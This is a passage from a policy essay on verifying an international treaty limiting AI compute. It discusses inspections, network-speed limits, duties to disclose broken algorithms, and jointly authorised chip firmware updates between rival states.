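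A party that can raise the alarm without presenting evidence can act on secret intelligence, but it could also use false alarms to get inspectors into its rival's buildings. To discourage this, the inspections should apply equally to both sides, and each party should have only one such alarm a year.

The three-day deadline is realistic only if inspectors already have visas, equipment and access. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, as Soviet and then Russian inspectors were in Utah. A similar permanent presence at the largest data centres would keep some verification working even if the cryptography failed.

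Scher and Thiergart expect that physical access can often substitute for technical mechanisms that aren't ready. They also suggest limiting network speeds, for example by giving each group of 128 chips fast internal links but an outside connection too slow for training. Inspectors could impose this limit in an emergency, and the chips could still process users' text prompts. Wasil and colleagues list methods that need no cryptography on the chip, including whistleblowers, thermal imaging, customs records and energy monitoring. Electricity use gives only a rough estimate of computation, so a small violation could go unnoticed.

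### Whether a duty to disclose breaks would work

The treaty could require each party to report any break of an algorithm in the annex. A state that complied would give up an advantage under the treaty and, if the algorithm is widely used, a way to read the secrets of banks, armies and other governments, because the break loses value as soon as its targets switch to another algorithm.

States already weigh whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. The United States and Britain both have review processes that favour disclosure but allow exceptions for intelligence work. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but the remaining 9% may have been the most useful. One flaw it reportedly kept for about five years leaked in 2017, and the WannaCry attackers used it to disable computers around the world. Since 2021, China has required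 technology suppliers to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and it restricts what researchers may tell foreigners about them.

None of these governments promises to tell a rival first. In the December 2026 case, Anthropic says the companies consulted closely with the US government on what to disclose and when. The lattice results, by contrast, went to several members of CIRG before publication. A treaty could require companies to follow the second practice and send their findings through the review body, but the governments would have to give up seeing them first.

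A violation would be very hard to prove. If A announces a break in 2035, B can't tell whether A found it that week or in 2030, and evidence of earlier knowledge would probably have to come from a leak or a defector. If A expects a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least 20 times as large as the benefit of staying silent to deter it. Few penalties between great powers are that large, other than ending the treaty.

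Having each party contribute its own scheme improves the incentives only when a party finds a weakness in the scheme it contributed. If A finds a weakness in its own scheme, it has a reason to replace it, because A relies on that scheme to believe B's reports. If A finds a weakness in B's scheme, silence would help A forge its own reports. The duty to disclose weaknesses is therefore harder to obey when they are in the other party's scheme, which is also when the duty is most needed.

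I would still include the duty, since it gives an honest government a legal reason to overrule its intelligence agency, but no check should depend on it. The right to add a scheme or raise an alarm without explanation is more useful, because it lets a state act on a discovery without revealing its method. Using that right still reveals something, as the speculation after the NSA's warning showed.

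### Who controls the updates

Replacing algorithms requires new firmware, and whoever can install firmware can also make a chip spy on its owner, falsify reports or shut down. A state may reasonably regard an algorithm update from its rival as a weapon. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, and the company denied that the chips had any. A treaty that gave an American company sole control of updates would make that suspicion much worse.

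The usual approach is joint authorisation, in which a chip installs an update only if both A and B have signed it. Each side should read the source code, compile it on its own machines and check that the result matches the other's byte for byte. Otherwise, a party could show its rival clean code and ship different code. The update keys should be hash-based, like the other root keys, and the chip should reject older versions.

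Joint authorisation works only if the hardware enforces it. If the start-up code in a chip's read-only memory accepts anything NVIDIA has signed, then NVIDIA, or a government able to compel it, can bypass joint authorisation. For such chips, a separate guarantee processor has to hold both parties' public keys and check firmware before the chip runs it. Both sides also have to inspect samples of that processor, since a hidden circuit could let unauthorised firmware through.

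Requiring two signatures also gives each party a veto. A party that had secretly broken the current scheme could block its replacement while claiming to have found a bug in the new code. Giving a neutral state a casting vote would end the deadlock, but that state and one party could then together take control of the other party's chips. Neither great power is likely to accept that risk.

The parties can avoid most of this by separating installation from activation. Both must approve code before it goes onto a chip, but either may later activate a standby signature scheme that both have already approved. Activation can only add a signature, so B can't use it to remove a scheme that A trusts. B can still stall by vetoing an update after the standby schemes have run out.

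The treaty must also specify what happens to the chips during a deadlock. With the expiring firmware of *International Security Applications*, every chip would stop, which would put more pressure on the side with more chips. If A has a million chips and B has 200,000, A would lose five times as much computing power, and B could demand concessions in return for its signature. A better default is to let chips keep running the last approved firmware, with more frequent inspections and slower network links until the parties agree. This would inconvenience both, but neither could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign.
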